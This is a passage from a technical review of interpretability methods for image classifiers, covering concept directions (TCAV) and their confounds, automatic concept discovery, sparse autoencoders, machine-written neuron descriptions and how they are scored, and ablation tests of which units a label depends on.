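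TCAV results can also depend on which layer is tested, so a conclusion drawn from one layer may not hold in another. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) learned directions for stripes in several layers of a ResNet-50, and each direction separated striped from other photographs with more than 96% accuracy. TCAV scores from a late layer implied that stripes raise the "tiger" and "leopard" outputs, but scores from earlier layers showed no such sensitivity. Across 6 classes and 16 concepts, results from at least a quarter of the layers contradicted those from the others in 14% of cases.

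### When fur comes with a sofa

A more serious objection is that the direction may also include things that often appear with fur. In the example with two units, suppose the first unit responds to fur and the second to sofas. The probe gave the second unit a weight of 0.6 because many of the fur photographs show pets indoors. Suppose also that the network's "cat" output depends only on the sofa unit, rising at a rate of 1. For every photograph, S = 0 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 0.6, so "fur" gets the maximum TCAV score of 1.

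Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) produced this error in a real network in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*. They trained the network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, with 90% of the horizontal bars coloured red and 90% of the vertical ones green. The network learned to ignore colour, and its prediction stayed the same when the researchers recoloured a bar, but the TCAV score for colour was still 1.0.

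They also pasted an object, such as a dog, into photographs of bathrooms and showers, and varied how often it appeared in each. Because they could add or remove the object, they could measure its true effect on the classifier's probability for "bathroom".

| Bathrooms with the object | Showers with the object | True effect | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.13 | 0.72 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.33 | 0.94 |
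| 95% | 5% | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.69 | 1.00 |

One of the last two columns is a change in probability and the other is a share of photographs, so a gap between them in the same row proves little. TCAV also ranks the four cases correctly, but its scores hardly differ between an effect of 0.33 and one twice as large, and the bars show that a score can be high when there is no effect.

Nicolson and colleagues found the same problem with drawings of coloured shapes. When triangles were the only red shapes in the training images, the directions for "red" and "triangle" became more similar, and "red" received a high score for the class "striped triangles". The network made no errors on the 2,374 test images of striped triangles, so it probably did not rely on red.

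### Controls for a concept direction

One control tests whether a probe's accuracy comes from its own learning rather than from the network's representation. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, train the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real task. For photographs, one could give each breed of cat and dog a random label and test the probe on new photographs of the same breeds. If the probe scores 90% for fur and 85% for the random labels, most of its success may come from its capacity to memorise. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments on language models, probes for parts of speech were about as accurate on one layer as on a random representation, and a large difference appeared only after subtracting the control accuracy.

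Barez and colleagues recommend this check, and Hewitt and Liang call the difference "selectivity". However, a probe that detects sofas instead of fur could still pass. Sofas accompany fur in the photographs, so the probe would do well on the fur labels and badly on the random ones.

Choosing better photographs without the concept can help. A "fur" probe trained against random photographs could succeed by detecting animals, but if the negative set showed hairless cats on sofas, it would have to detect something closer to fur. Kim and colleagues describe a version that trains the probe to separate one concept from related ones, such as stripes from dots and meshes. Nicolson and colleagues compared two negative sets for medical features, such as irregular streaks, in a skin-cancer classifier. Probes were 50% to 65% accurate when trained against random images, and 60% to 75% accurate when trained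 against images that experts had marked as lacking the feature. Probes for irrelevant details such as rulers and dark corners were 80% to 90% accurate, so high accuracy may just mean that a concept is easy to see.

Another option is to correct the directions afterwards. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) reports that "beard" and "necktie" get similar directions in a collection of celebrity photographs because both appear mostly on men. Its method adjusts the directions until they are at right angles while still pointing toward their own concepts. With the corrected directions, the researchers could suppress one concept with less effect on correlated ones. This is useful for editing, but the experimenter imposes the right angle. A network might have a single feature for "man with beard and tie", which the correction would split into two concepts that the network doesn't separate.

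The most convincing control is to change the concept in the image and leave everything else alone. Goyal and colleagues define the causal concept effect as

CaCE = E[f(image) | do(fur present)] − E[f(image) | do(fur absent)]

where f is the classifier's output, E is an average over images, and "do" means that the experimenter sets the concept instead of waiting for suitable photographs. This is easy with pasted objects but hard with fur. For realistic images, they trained a generative model to produce pairs that differ in one concept. Its estimates for the four rows of the table were 0.15, 0.31, 0.54 and 0.65, all close to the true effects. The generator learns from the same photographs as the classifier, though, so it may add a sofa when asked for fur, and Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully exclude this.

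CaCE uses only the network's inputs and outputs, so it shows whether the classifier uses fur but not which component does. Researchers could also train the probe on the same pairs of images, which would give it little besides fur to learn from.

### From a direction back to units

A direction gives some weight to nearly every unit in a layer, so it doesn't pick out a subnetwork. *HINT*, by Wang, Lee and Qi, adds a step that does. It uses a saliency method to find the positions in a layer that matter for a concept, and trains a linear classifier to separate them from the positions for other concepts and for the background. It then estimates each unit's Shapley value, a measure from game theory of how much a member contributes to a team, by adding the unit to many random groups of other units and averaging the change in the classifier's output. A unit can therefore score well even if it is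 useful only in combination with others.

As a check, they selected 20 units in a late layer of VGG19 and used only those to locate objects in photographs. Units chosen by Shapley value located the objects better than units chosen by the classifier's weights or at random. But the units were far from selective. One contributed to "animal", "vertebrate", "mammal", "carnivore" and "canine". Another contributed to both "bird" and "car", and the bird classifier responded to car wheels.

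HINT takes its concepts from ImageNet's labels and the WordNet categories above them, and Wang, Lee and Qi state that it can't go below the level of a label. It can find units for "cat" and "mammal" but not for "tail" or "paw". The Shapley calculation doesn't impose this limit, so with annotated parts one could apply it to a probe for "tail".

### Grouping pieces of photographs

All these methods test only concepts that someone has thought of. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) proposed ACE, a method that finds candidate concepts automatically. ACE takes about 50 photographs of one class and cuts each into segments at three levels of detail, which roughly correspond to textures, parts and whole objects. It enlarges every segment to the size of a full image and runs it through the network. It then groups segments with similar activations into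 clusters and discards segments that fit their cluster poorly. Each remaining cluster is a candidate concept, and ACE uses its segments as the concept photographs for computing a TCAV score.

For "police van", the important clusters included the tyres and the police logo, while the asphalt under the van was unimportant. For "basketball", the most important cluster was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues checked 50 training photographs and found jerseys in 48. A researcher who listed the concepts in advance might never have thought to test for jerseys.

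People found the clusters coherent. When 30 participants had to find the one segment out of six that didn't belong, they were right 99% of the time, compared with 97% for concepts that people had labelled by hand. They agreed less about names. On average, 56% of participants used the most common word for a cluster or a synonym. For one cluster, 19 participants used "human" or "person" and 8 used "face" or "head". That difference would matter for a cluster of cat faces, which could support either "head" or "cat".

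Ghorbani and colleagues also tested the concepts' importance by removing the five highest-scoring ones from photographs. The network then misclassified more than 80% of the photographs it had previously got right. They also pasted segments from the four most important concepts at random places on a blank image. For 20 of 100 classes, the network labeled more than 80% of these images correctly. So for some classes, the parts are enough even when they don't form a whole object. This supports the idea that the network counts parts, but not that it has a circuit that assembles them in the right arrangement.

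### Splitting activations into ingredients

ACE puts each segment in one cluster, so a picture of fur on a sofa has to count as either fur or sofa. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, avoid this by treating each image crop as a mixture. They collect photographs that the network labels "cat", whether or not the label is right, since the aim is to explain the network. They cut out random crops, record the activations in a table A with one row per crop, and look for two smaller tables with

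A ≈ U Wᵀ

Here each column of W is a concept direction, U records how much of each concept a crop contains, and neither table may contain negative numbers. If "fur" is (2, 0, 1) and "sofa" is (0, 3, 1), a crop with activations (4, 3, 3) is two parts fur and one part sofa. Because no number is negative, concepts cannot cancel each other out, which tends to make them easier to recognise.

If a concept looks confusing, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops that contain the most of it and repeats the procedure in an earlier layer to find subconcepts. In tests with 73 people, participants chose the subconcept over the original concept as the better match for a crop about three quarters of the time. Subconcepts also made it somewhat easier to pick out the crop that didn't belong, although for experts the difference could have been due to chance.

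CRAFT doesn't use TCAV to measure importance. It scales each concept in U up and down at random, feeds the rebuilt activations to the rest of the network, and computes the total Sobol index:

importance of concept i = (average variance of the output when only concept i varies) / (total variance of the output)

A concept that doesn't affect the output scores 0. Because the rest of the network processes the altered activations, this index comes much closer to testing whether the network uses the concept than TCAV's slope, which describes only the effect of a tiny change in the activations. Removing concepts in order of this index also changed the output faster than removing them in order of TCAV score.

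The concepts for "chain saw" seem to be the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. Only the first two are parts of a chain saw. Seeing such lists can help people predict a network's behaviour. When a classifier with a hidden bias had to tell huskies from wolves, participants correctly predicted 95.5% of its answers after training with CRAFT and 62.9% after training without explanations. But when the classes were two similar species of fox, participants did slightly worse with CRAFT's explanations than with none.

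With both methods, the experimenter chooses the layer (or the layer to start from) and the number of concepts, and then names the results. The split is also generally not unique, as Fel and colleagues acknowledge. In the example, another pair of directions might rebuild the activations equally well but mix fur with sofa, so a neat list of concepts may not match the ones the network uses.

### Sparse autoencoders

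Sparse autoencoders, which supplied the features in Colin and colleagues' naming study, apply a similar idea to the whole network instead of one class. They compute features z from a layer's activations x and then try to rebuild x:

z = TopK(W₁(x − b)), x̂ = W₂z + b

TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts W₁, W₂ and b to bring x̂ close to x. Each feature has its own direction in W₂, and there can be more features than units, so superposed concepts such as cars and dogs can get separate features.

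Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) carried out the largest manual study in vision, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*. They trained autoencoders on the layers of three transformers, one that learned from labels, one from captions (CLIP) and one from images alone (DINOv2). They first compared the autoencoders' features with ordinary neurons by rating 640 examples per layer as interpretable, perhaps interpretable or not interpretable, without knowing which were features and which were neurons. Sixteen people from outside the field did the same. Both groups rated the features clearly higher in every layer.

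The researchers then annotated 200 features per layer, about 6,600 in all, and cross-checked one another's descriptions. Features in early layers mostly detected colours, lines and similar patterns, while those in later layers mostly detected objects and their parts, much as LeCun, Bengio and Hinton described. One feature responded to the foreheads of various animals. Features in the middle layers were the hardest to interpret. Some seemed to represent the gap between two objects, or the point where parallel lines appear to meet.

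This is good evidence that autoencoder features are easier to describe than neurons, and some of them correspond to body parts, but it is weaker evidence that the descriptions are right. The annotators worked from the images, patches and classes that activated each feature most strongly, and such examples can mislead all the annotators in the same way. The autoencoders also left up to 15% of the variation in the activations unexplained, and that part could contain a concept the features miss.

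A feature can also be narrower than its obvious name suggests. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on a 92.2%-accurate aircraft classifier, turning 768 activations at each position into 8,192 features. One feature responded mainly to rear landing gear, but all of its strongest examples came from the Boeing 737, and some showed the engine region instead. Windows had at least two features, one for business jets and one for airliners. A cat classifier might have one feature for Siamese tails and another for tabby tails, but none for tails in general.

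Sharma picked eight features for closer study because they were varied and easy to interpret, so this sample doesn't show how common such features are. Sharma suppressed them, using random features as a control, and found that the information behind a prediction was often spread over several features and image regions.

Two other papers from 2026 address the lack of a reference answer. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* argues that the field lacks realistic images with known concepts for testing these autoencoders. An existing set of bird pictures with one attribute swapped at a time was designed for another kind of model. *Beyond SAEs* examines whether autoencoders trained from different random starting points find the same features. If one run finds a feature for tails and the next doesn't, the feature may reflect the autoencoder more than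 the network. Training an autoencoder on a network with random weights would be a further control.

### What happens to concepts when weights disappear

These tools can also show whether removing weights makes a network's concepts cleaner. Ghosh and Batmanghelich (2023), in *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis with Explainability Methods*, repeatedly removed the smallest 10% of a bird classifier's remaining weights and retrained the network a little each time. At each stage they trained probes for annotated attributes, such as bill shape and breast colour, and a simple model that predicted the species from the probes' outputs. They listed the three attributes that this model weighted most heavily for each species.

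A hooked bill was the top attribute for the black-footed albatross at every published stage. The house sparrow's list kept a grey breast, but a notched tail and a cone-shaped bill replaced black upperparts and a brown main colour. When 72.9% of the weights remained, the white pelican's three attributes were all yellow, although the bird is white.

The paper's table covers ten species, so one can count how many of the 30 original attributes survived:

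| Weights remaining | Original attributes still in the top three |
|---|---|
| 90% | 19 of 30 |
| 72.9% | 12 of 30 |
| 23% | 6 of 30 |

The lists change, but some of the changes are trivial. "Grey breast" and "grey underparts" describe nearly the same feathers, and small differences in training could change which comes first. Counting the changes between two unpruned networks trained from different starting points would show how much the lists vary without pruning.

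Another problem is that the lists describe what is present in the pruned network, which may not be what the network relies on. With about 28% of the weights left, the classifier's accuracy had fallen from 84.8% to 48%, while the simple model built on its probes still reached 66%. The probes were evidently recovering information that the classifier did not use in its output.

Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025) avoided the drop in accuracy in *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*. They trained a ResNet-18 on ten ImageNet classes, removed the smallest weights, reset the others to their starting values and trained again. Accuracy was 84.2% for the full network and stayed between 83.1% and 85.6% with up to 70% of the weights removed. They then applied CRAFT to the "parachute" class at each stage.

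In the full network, the most important concept was brightly coloured canopies against a blue sky. With 10% or 20% of the weights removed, the main concepts were still recognisable views of parachutes. From 30%, the concepts increasingly mixed parachutes with water, folds of fabric or unrelated textures. At 70%, the top concept still contained parachutes, but most of the others were mixed or irrelevant, and some included text.

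If this holds more generally, a subnetwork can keep its accuracy while its concepts become harder to name. But the evidence comes from one class in one kind of network, and the researchers judged the concepts by eye. CRAFT also returned ten concepts at every stage, so it would have returned ten even for a network that used only four. Suwal and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Frankle and Bau used Network Dissection and found that a heavily pruned ResNet-50 kept most of its recognisable concepts.

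Both pruning studies removed small weights regardless of class and then retrained the rest to recognise every class, so neither examined a subnetwork for a single label. A "cat" mask like those Wang, Hu and Su learned leaves the surviving weights unchanged and has to preserve only one output. It could therefore keep a clear representation of the cat's tail that general pruning would blur, or discard the tail because the head is enough for the label. Retraining can also create new concepts in a pruned network, which a fixed mask can do only by removing weights.

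The fixed weights allow a more direct test. One could learn the fur direction in the full classifier, apply the cat mask, and check whether that direction still separates furry from hairless cats in the same layer. If it separates them no better than under a random mask of equal size, the search for a cat subnetwork did not preferentially preserve the fur direction.

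## Descriptions written by machines and how they are scored

A single autoencoder can produce thousands of features, more than people can easily name by hand, so researchers increasingly have another model write the descriptions. A fluent description such as "cat tail" may be just as wrong when a model writes it as when a person does.

### How a model arrives at "cat tail"

The quickest method matches units to words using CLIP, a model trained on images with captions. CLIP turns an image into one list of numbers and a text into another, and the two lists are similar when the text fits the image. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) uses CLIP to score how well each of the 20,000 most common English words fits each photograph in a collection. It then records a unit's average activation on each photograph and finds the word whose scores follow those activations most closely. A unit that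 fires mainly on the photographs CLIP rates highest for "tail" gets the label "tail". Nobody has to outline objects in the photographs, and labelling every unit in five layers of ResNet-50 took four minutes.

The correct label for an output unit is the name of its class. CLIP-Dissect's labels were more similar to these names than Network Dissection's, scoring 0.79 to 0.69 when similarity was measured with CLIP itself and 0.53 to 0.30 when it was measured with an unrelated language model. Oikarinen and Weng also rated the labels of 500 randomly chosen units and judged 65.5% to be a good match.

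A second approach treats the task as writing a caption. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced MILAN, which looks at the 15 images that most activate a unit, with the active regions highlighted. Its training data came from people who had described such sets of regions, with three descriptions for each of 20,000 units. MILAN chooses the description d with the highest value of

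log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

where E is the set of highlighted regions, p(d | E) is the estimated probability that a person would describe them as d, and p(d) is the probability of that description for any unit. The second term favours specific descriptions. Suppose people would write "animal" for these regions 30% of the time and "cat tail" 20% of the time, but for units in general the figures are 10% and 0.1%. With λ = 0.2, the value MILAN's developers used, "animal" scores −0.74 and "cat tail" scores −0.23, so MILAN would choose "cat tail".

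MILAN's descriptions matched human descriptions better than Network Dissection's did, but it described brass instruments as "noodle dishes" and left out cupcakes when describing a unit for dog faces and cupcakes. Agreement with human descriptions is also a doubtful standard, because people wrote them from the same kind of top-activating images that MILAN used.

Both methods work from a fixed collection of images, which may contain no ropes. An agent can look for its own counterexamples. One such agent, MAIA, is a vision-language model that writes small programs to run experiments on a unit. The version used in *AnyBottle* (2026) can fetch the unit's top photographs, generate images from text, edit existing images, and read the unit's activation on any of them. It has 25 rounds before it must give a description. To test whether a unit responds to tails, it could edit the tail out of a photograph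 or generate an image of a coiled rope. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes a successor with more freedom to design experiments.

### Scoring a description as a prediction

A good description should let someone predict which images activate the unit. The human prediction tasks also measured this. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows that nearly all of the seemingly different evaluation methods in 19 studies compare two lists. One list gives the unit's activation on each image. The other records whether each image fits the description, with labels that come from annotators, a model, or the prompt that generated the image.

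Suppose the unit fires on A images, the description fits C images, and B images are in both groups. Then

recall = B / A

precision = B / C

F1 = 2B / (A + C)

IoU = B / (A + C − B)

Recall is the share of images that fit the description among those on which the unit fires, and precision is the share on which the unit fires among those that fit the description. These roles were reversed for the class subnetworks, where the label was the truth and the subnetwork made the prediction. F1 is high only if both precision and recall are high. IoU here compares sets of images instead of regions, and it always ranks descriptions in the same order as F1.

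Other scores use the size of the activations. Correlation measures how closely the two lists rise and fall together, from −1 to 1. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a random image fitting the description activates the unit more than a random image that doesn't, with ties counting as half. The difference of mean activations is the unit's average activation on images that fit the description minus its average on the rest.

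For example, a unit might have activation 1 on the 100 photographs out of 1,000 that show a cat's tail, and 0 on the rest. The description "tail" also fits 25 photographs of other animals' tails, "animal" fits 500 photographs, and "ginger cat's tail" fits 25 of the 100.

| Score | "Cat tail" | "Tail" | "Animal" | "Ginger cat's tail" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
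| F1 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| IoU | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Correlation | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| AUC | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Difference of means | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.92 |

Recall is the same for "tail" and "animal", because every photograph that activates the unit contains both. Precision doesn't penalize descriptions that are too narrow, so "ginger cat's tail" gets a perfect score even though it misses three quarters of the unit's activity. AUC and the difference of means are also higher for that description than for "tail".

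Much of the evidence on what units represent measures only recall, because it comes from people checking a label against a unit's top images, as Network Dissection's raters did. Recall also showed that the invented tail-and-rope unit was unselective. It is a fair test of selectivity if the experimenter fixes the concept in advance, but a model that chooses the concept itself can raise its recall by choosing a broader one.

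### Deleting and adding labels

Oikarinen and colleagues used these two weaknesses to test the scores. Both tests start with the correct concept for a unit and the list of images that fit it. The Missing Labels test removes a random half of the positive labels, which imitates a description that is too narrow. The Extra Labels test adds positive labels to random images until their number doubles, which imitates a description that is too broad. A sound score should fall in both tests. For the cat-tail unit, IoU falls from 1 to 0.5 in both, but precision stays at 1 in the Missing Labels test and recall stays at 1 in the Extra Labels test.

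Both tests were run on vision and language models. With every score scaled to run from 0 to 1, a unit counted if its score fell by more than 0.001. To pass, a score had to fall for over 90% of units in both tests and in simulations with ideal units.

| Score | Fell in Missing Labels test | Fell in Extra Labels test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99% | 0% | Fail |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | Fail |
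| F1 | 94% | 100% | Pass |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | Pass |
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | Pass |
| AUC, as defined above | 53% | 100% | Fail |
| AUC with the two lists swapped | 95% | 59% | Fail |
| Difference of means | 60% | 99% | Fail |

Of the 18 scores compared, only five passed, including cosine similarity, which resembles correlation, and the area under the precision-recall curve.

Most of the failures come from rare concepts. Suppose a unit fires on 10 of 100,000 photographs and a description fits only 5 of the 10. The other 5 are a tiny share of the 99,995 photographs that don't fit the description, so AUC drops only from 1 to 0.99998, while IoU drops to 0.5. AUC is therefore least useful for concepts such as tails and paws, which are rare in most collections, and for autoencoder features, which are meant to fire rarely.

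A good scoring method can also fail because of how the examples are chosen. To save money, many studies of language models compute correlation on a sample that is half the unit's strongest examples and half random ones. When Oikarinen and colleagues did this with 25 of each, correlation no longer passed the Extra Labels test, where it fell for only 60% of units. With so many top examples in the sample, correlation behaves more like recall.

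They also tested the scores on units whose concept is known, mostly output units, and measured how consistently each score ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones. Correlation did best, at 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.81 for F1 and IoU, 0.70 for the difference of means and 0.67 for recall. They caution that output units may differ from the hidden units that people want to explain.

Oikarinen and colleagues say that passing the two tests is a minimum requirement. Passing doesn't make the labels correct, and even a perfect score isn't evidence that the network uses the concept. The better scores also require more labels. Recall needs them only for a unit's top images, while IoU and correlation need them for the whole collection, or at least a fair sample of it.

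### Generating images from the description

One way to avoid labelling is to generate images that fit the description. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, give the description to a text-to-image model, run the images through the network, and compare the unit's activations with its activations on a control set of ordinary photographs. They report the AUC and the difference of means, which they divide by the standard deviation of the control activations.

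They first tested this on output units. Across four networks, the true class name had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, while randomly chosen names had 0.44 to 0.49 (0.5 is chance). The units responded only slightly more to synthetic images than to photographs of the same class. This control shows that a unit doesn't score well just because the test images are synthetic.

Kopf and colleagues then compared description methods on hidden units near the end of six networks. Average AUC ranged from 0.78 to 0.95 for CLIP-Dissect and from 0.73 to 0.96 for INVERT, which searches labelled data for the concept with the best AUC. MILAN's average ranged from 0.44 to 0.65, close to chance, even though it had beaten earlier methods at matching human descriptions. MILAN scored low partly because it often produces descriptions like "white areas" or "similar patterns", which are hard to turn into an image.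 A vague description that is true of the top images can satisfy a human judge and still predict very little.

CoSy is much better at detecting a wrong description than an incomplete one. Images generated from "tail" would reliably activate the tail-and-rope unit, so "tail" would score well even though it leaves out the ropes. Generated images supply only positive examples, and nobody checks the control photographs for tails. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that such labels are incomplete from the start, so CoSy needs scores that tolerate missing labels. These scores fail the Missing Labels test. They suggest measuring precision on generated images and recall on real ones, then combining the two into F1.

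### Newer methods and agents

The limits of CoSy matter for judging the newest results, including *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026), which uses a language model to improve a unit's description in rounds. The model receives a list of concepts with the average activation each one produced, and proposes a new concept. An image generator then makes five pictures of that concept, and the unit's average activation on them becomes the concept's score. The cycle repeats ten times. For one unit, the early candidates included "pool table" and "dumbbell", and the process arrived at "weightlifting".

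LINE's average AUC on CoSy was 0.95, compared with 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect, the best of the older methods. Zaigrajew and colleagues also computed the correlation between a unit's activations on ordinary photographs and a vision-language model's estimate of how well each photograph fits the description. LINE averaged about 0.05, against 0.04 for the best competitor. When LINE used only the best label from its starting vocabulary, without the rounds of improvement, its AUC was 0.90 and the correlation was still about 0.05. The rounds therefore found concepts that activate the unit more strongly but hardly improved predictions of its activations on ordinary photographs.

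A correlation of 0.05 is tiny, though it may understate how good the descriptions are. The vision-language model's estimates vary even among photographs that have nothing to do with the concept, which would lower the correlation even for a perfect description. Computing the correlation for output units, with their true names as the descriptions, would show how much this variation lowers it.

It is also unclear whether agents do better than a single well-informed guess. The best evidence comes from studies of language models. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to explain the components of six circuits that people had already analysed. The agent averaged 14 tool calls per component, but its explanations matched the published ones about as well as those of a model that received a fixed set of experimental results and answered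 once. By contrast, *Automated interpretability and feature discovery in language models with agents* reports that a system of several agents that test competing hypotheses improved on one-shot descriptions.

Published explanations are an imperfect standard for scoring new ones. Earlier work had described one component in Haklay and colleagues' comparison as attending to the previous word, but that word received the most attention in only 42% of 150 new examples. The agent's underlying model also showed signs of having memorised at least one of the published analyses. An agent asked to explain InceptionV1's well-known units might also recall published explanations instead of investigating the units.

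### When the describer also marks the test

Each of these scores depends on a list of which images fit the description. If the model that wrote the description also supplies the list, its mistakes in one can offset its mistakes in the other.

Suppose a vision-language model mistakes ropes for tails. Given the top images of the tail-and-rope unit, it produces the description "tail". The test photographs include 100 with tails and 100 with ropes, and the unit fires on 186 photographs, 90 with tails and 80 with ropes. With correct labels, the description has an IoU of 90/196, or 0.46. If the same model labels the test photographs, it marks the ropes as tails too, and the IoU rises to 170/216, or 0.79, although neither the unit nor the description has changed. A score that passes both of Oikarinen's tests wouldn't help, because the error is in the labels.

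Many current pipelines come close to this arrangement. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) uses one prompt to get a description of a unit and a second to identify which test examples fit it, and these answers determine the F1 score. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) has a vision-language model describe a neuron's top 20 images and decide whether the neuron has a single meaning, though it also checks the approach on a held-out prediction task. *DECODE* (2026) acknowledges that a model may favour its own descriptions when it scores them, and argues that yes-or-no questions reduce the problem. Such questions probably reduce any preference for familiar wording, but a model that mistakes ropes for tails will make the same mistake when answering them.

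Circularity can also come from shared tools or training data. LINE and CoSy use the same image generator, so LINE may find descriptions that suit how that generator depicts a concept. When Zaigrajew and colleagues gave LINE a different generator, its AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.93, so the effect was small. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) train models to describe their own features, using the output of existing interpretability methods as the correct answers. A model trained this way can learn those methods' errors, and a test against the same methods would count the errors as correct.

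The simplest remedy is to take the labels from another source, such as human annotations or at least a different model, and to use photographs that were not used to write the description. A different model only partly solves the problem, since two models trained on similar captions may confuse the same things.

A score may not reflect the description even when the labels are independent. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined a common test for language models in which a scorer decides whether the marked words in a passage fit a description. In stored tests of 500 features of GPT-2, a small language model, the passages that should fail had more marked words on average than those that should pass (3.6 against 1.9). A rule that only counted marks, and was given the number used in the failing passages, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.97, compared with 0.84 for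 the language models that read the descriptions.

These models may not have used the shortcut. Chen retested one of them with the shortcut removed, and its score didn't change. But a score of 0.84 is weak evidence for a description when a rule that ignores the description scores higher. Chen also cites two studies in which autoencoder features from untrained networks, or features with random directions, scored close to ordinary ones.

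Chen recommends reporting each score beside the best score possible without the description, and repeating the test with descriptions shuffled between features. On passages built without the shortcuts, one scorer's predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the activations when it was given the right description and 0.01 when it was given a shuffled one. CoSy's random class names are a similar control for images, but Kopf and colleagues applied them only to output units. For a hidden unit described as "cat tail", one could generate images from the descriptions of other units in the same layer and check that they score clearly lower.

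## Removing or changing parts of the network

Even an accurate description of a unit does not show that the network uses it. To test whether the "cat" output depends on a unit, researchers switch off or alter that unit, leave the rest of the network alone, and measure how the output changes.

### Three ways to switch off a unit

Switching off part of a network is called ablation. Zero ablation sets a unit's activation to zero. Mean ablation sets it to the unit's average over a collection of photographs. Resample ablation replaces it with the unit's activation on a different photograph. All three remove the unit's information about the current photograph, but they can give different results because they substitute different values.

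Suppose a unit has activation 6 when a tail is visible and 4 otherwise. Tails are visible in 10% of the photographs, so its mean is 4.2. The network answers "cat" when

a + s − 8 > 0

where a is this unit's activation and s is the total from all the other units.

| Photograph | Intact | Zero | Mean | Value from a photograph without a tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, tail visible (s = 3) | 1 | −5 | −0.8 | −1 |
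| Cat, tail hidden (s = 5) | 1 | −3 | 1.2 | 1 |

All three methods change the answer for the first cat, which indicates that the unit matters. For the second cat, which has no tail to detect, only zero ablation changes the answer. This happens because the later layer is adjusted to an activation of at least 4 and never normally receives a zero.

The mean activation, 4.2, is also slightly abnormal, because this unit never has that value on a real photograph. With resampling, the result depends on the replacement photograph. If that photograph also showed a tail, the first cat's score would still be 1 and the unit would seem irrelevant.

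### Keeping a part and removing it

A subnetwork is sufficient for "cat" if it can still produce the label when researchers ablate everything else. It is necessary if ablating it breaks the label. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, measure sufficiency with a standard score:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m is a measure of performance, such as the average "cat" output. G is the whole network, C is the network with only the circuit intact, and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. If these give outputs of 12, 10 and 2, faithfulness is 8/10, or 0.8. The test for necessity uses the same score, but for the network without the circuit. If that network's output is 4, the score is 0.2. A lower score means the circuit is more necessary.

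A circuit that identified cat pictures only by detecting sofas could still get perfect scores on ablation tests, so researchers also have to connect the effect of an ablation to a concept.

### Twenty units for "ski resort"

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) tested necessity and sufficiency on a VGG-16 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The researchers used Network Dissection to match the 512 units in the network's last convolutional layer to concepts, using outlines from a segmentation model. They then set chosen units to zero, without retraining, and measured how well the network could tell one scene from all the others.

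For "ski resort", the four units that lowered accuracy most when each was removed alone matched snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Units kept in the layer | Accuracy for "ski resort" (chance is 50%) | Accuracy over all scenes (chance is 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All except the top 4 | 64.0% | not given |
| All except the top 20 | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the top 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

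So the top 20 units are necessary for "ski resort" and nearly sufficient within this layer, and removing them barely affects the other scenes. Averaged across all 365 scenes, removing a scene's top 20 units reduced accuracy on that scene to 53.0%, whereas removing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6 points. Bau and colleagues ranked the units on training photographs and measured accuracy on new ones, so chance in selecting the units can't explain the difference.

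This is strong evidence that the label depends on these units, but weaker evidence that it does so because they detect snow and mountains. Bau and colleagues chose the units by their effect and only then saw that their labels made sense. In a network trained on scenes, many sets of four units might seem relevant to a ski resort. The result would have been more convincing if they had named the expected concepts in advance, or checked that removing the snow unit reduced accuracy most on the snowiest photographs. Removing the top four units also eliminates only 17.4 of the 31.4 points by which the network beats chance, leaving a little under half of that margin.

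The same study also found that units important to many scenes matched human concepts better than units important to one scene or none. This fits poorly with the idea of a cat subnetwork. If object classifiers are similar, a unit that detects paws well probably also helps the network recognize dogs and foxes, and the units that matter only for "cat" may be the hardest to match to a human concept.

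The same paper describes a more direct test on networks that generate images. An experimenter can see in the picture which concept has gone, whereas a classifier's output shows only that a label has become less likely. When Bau and colleagues removed 20 tree units from a generator of church scenes, more than half of the tree pixels disappeared, and the generator drew the parts of the buildings behind them. Switching on door units added doors in reasonable places, such as where a window had been, but not in the sky.

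### Circuits that people traced by hand

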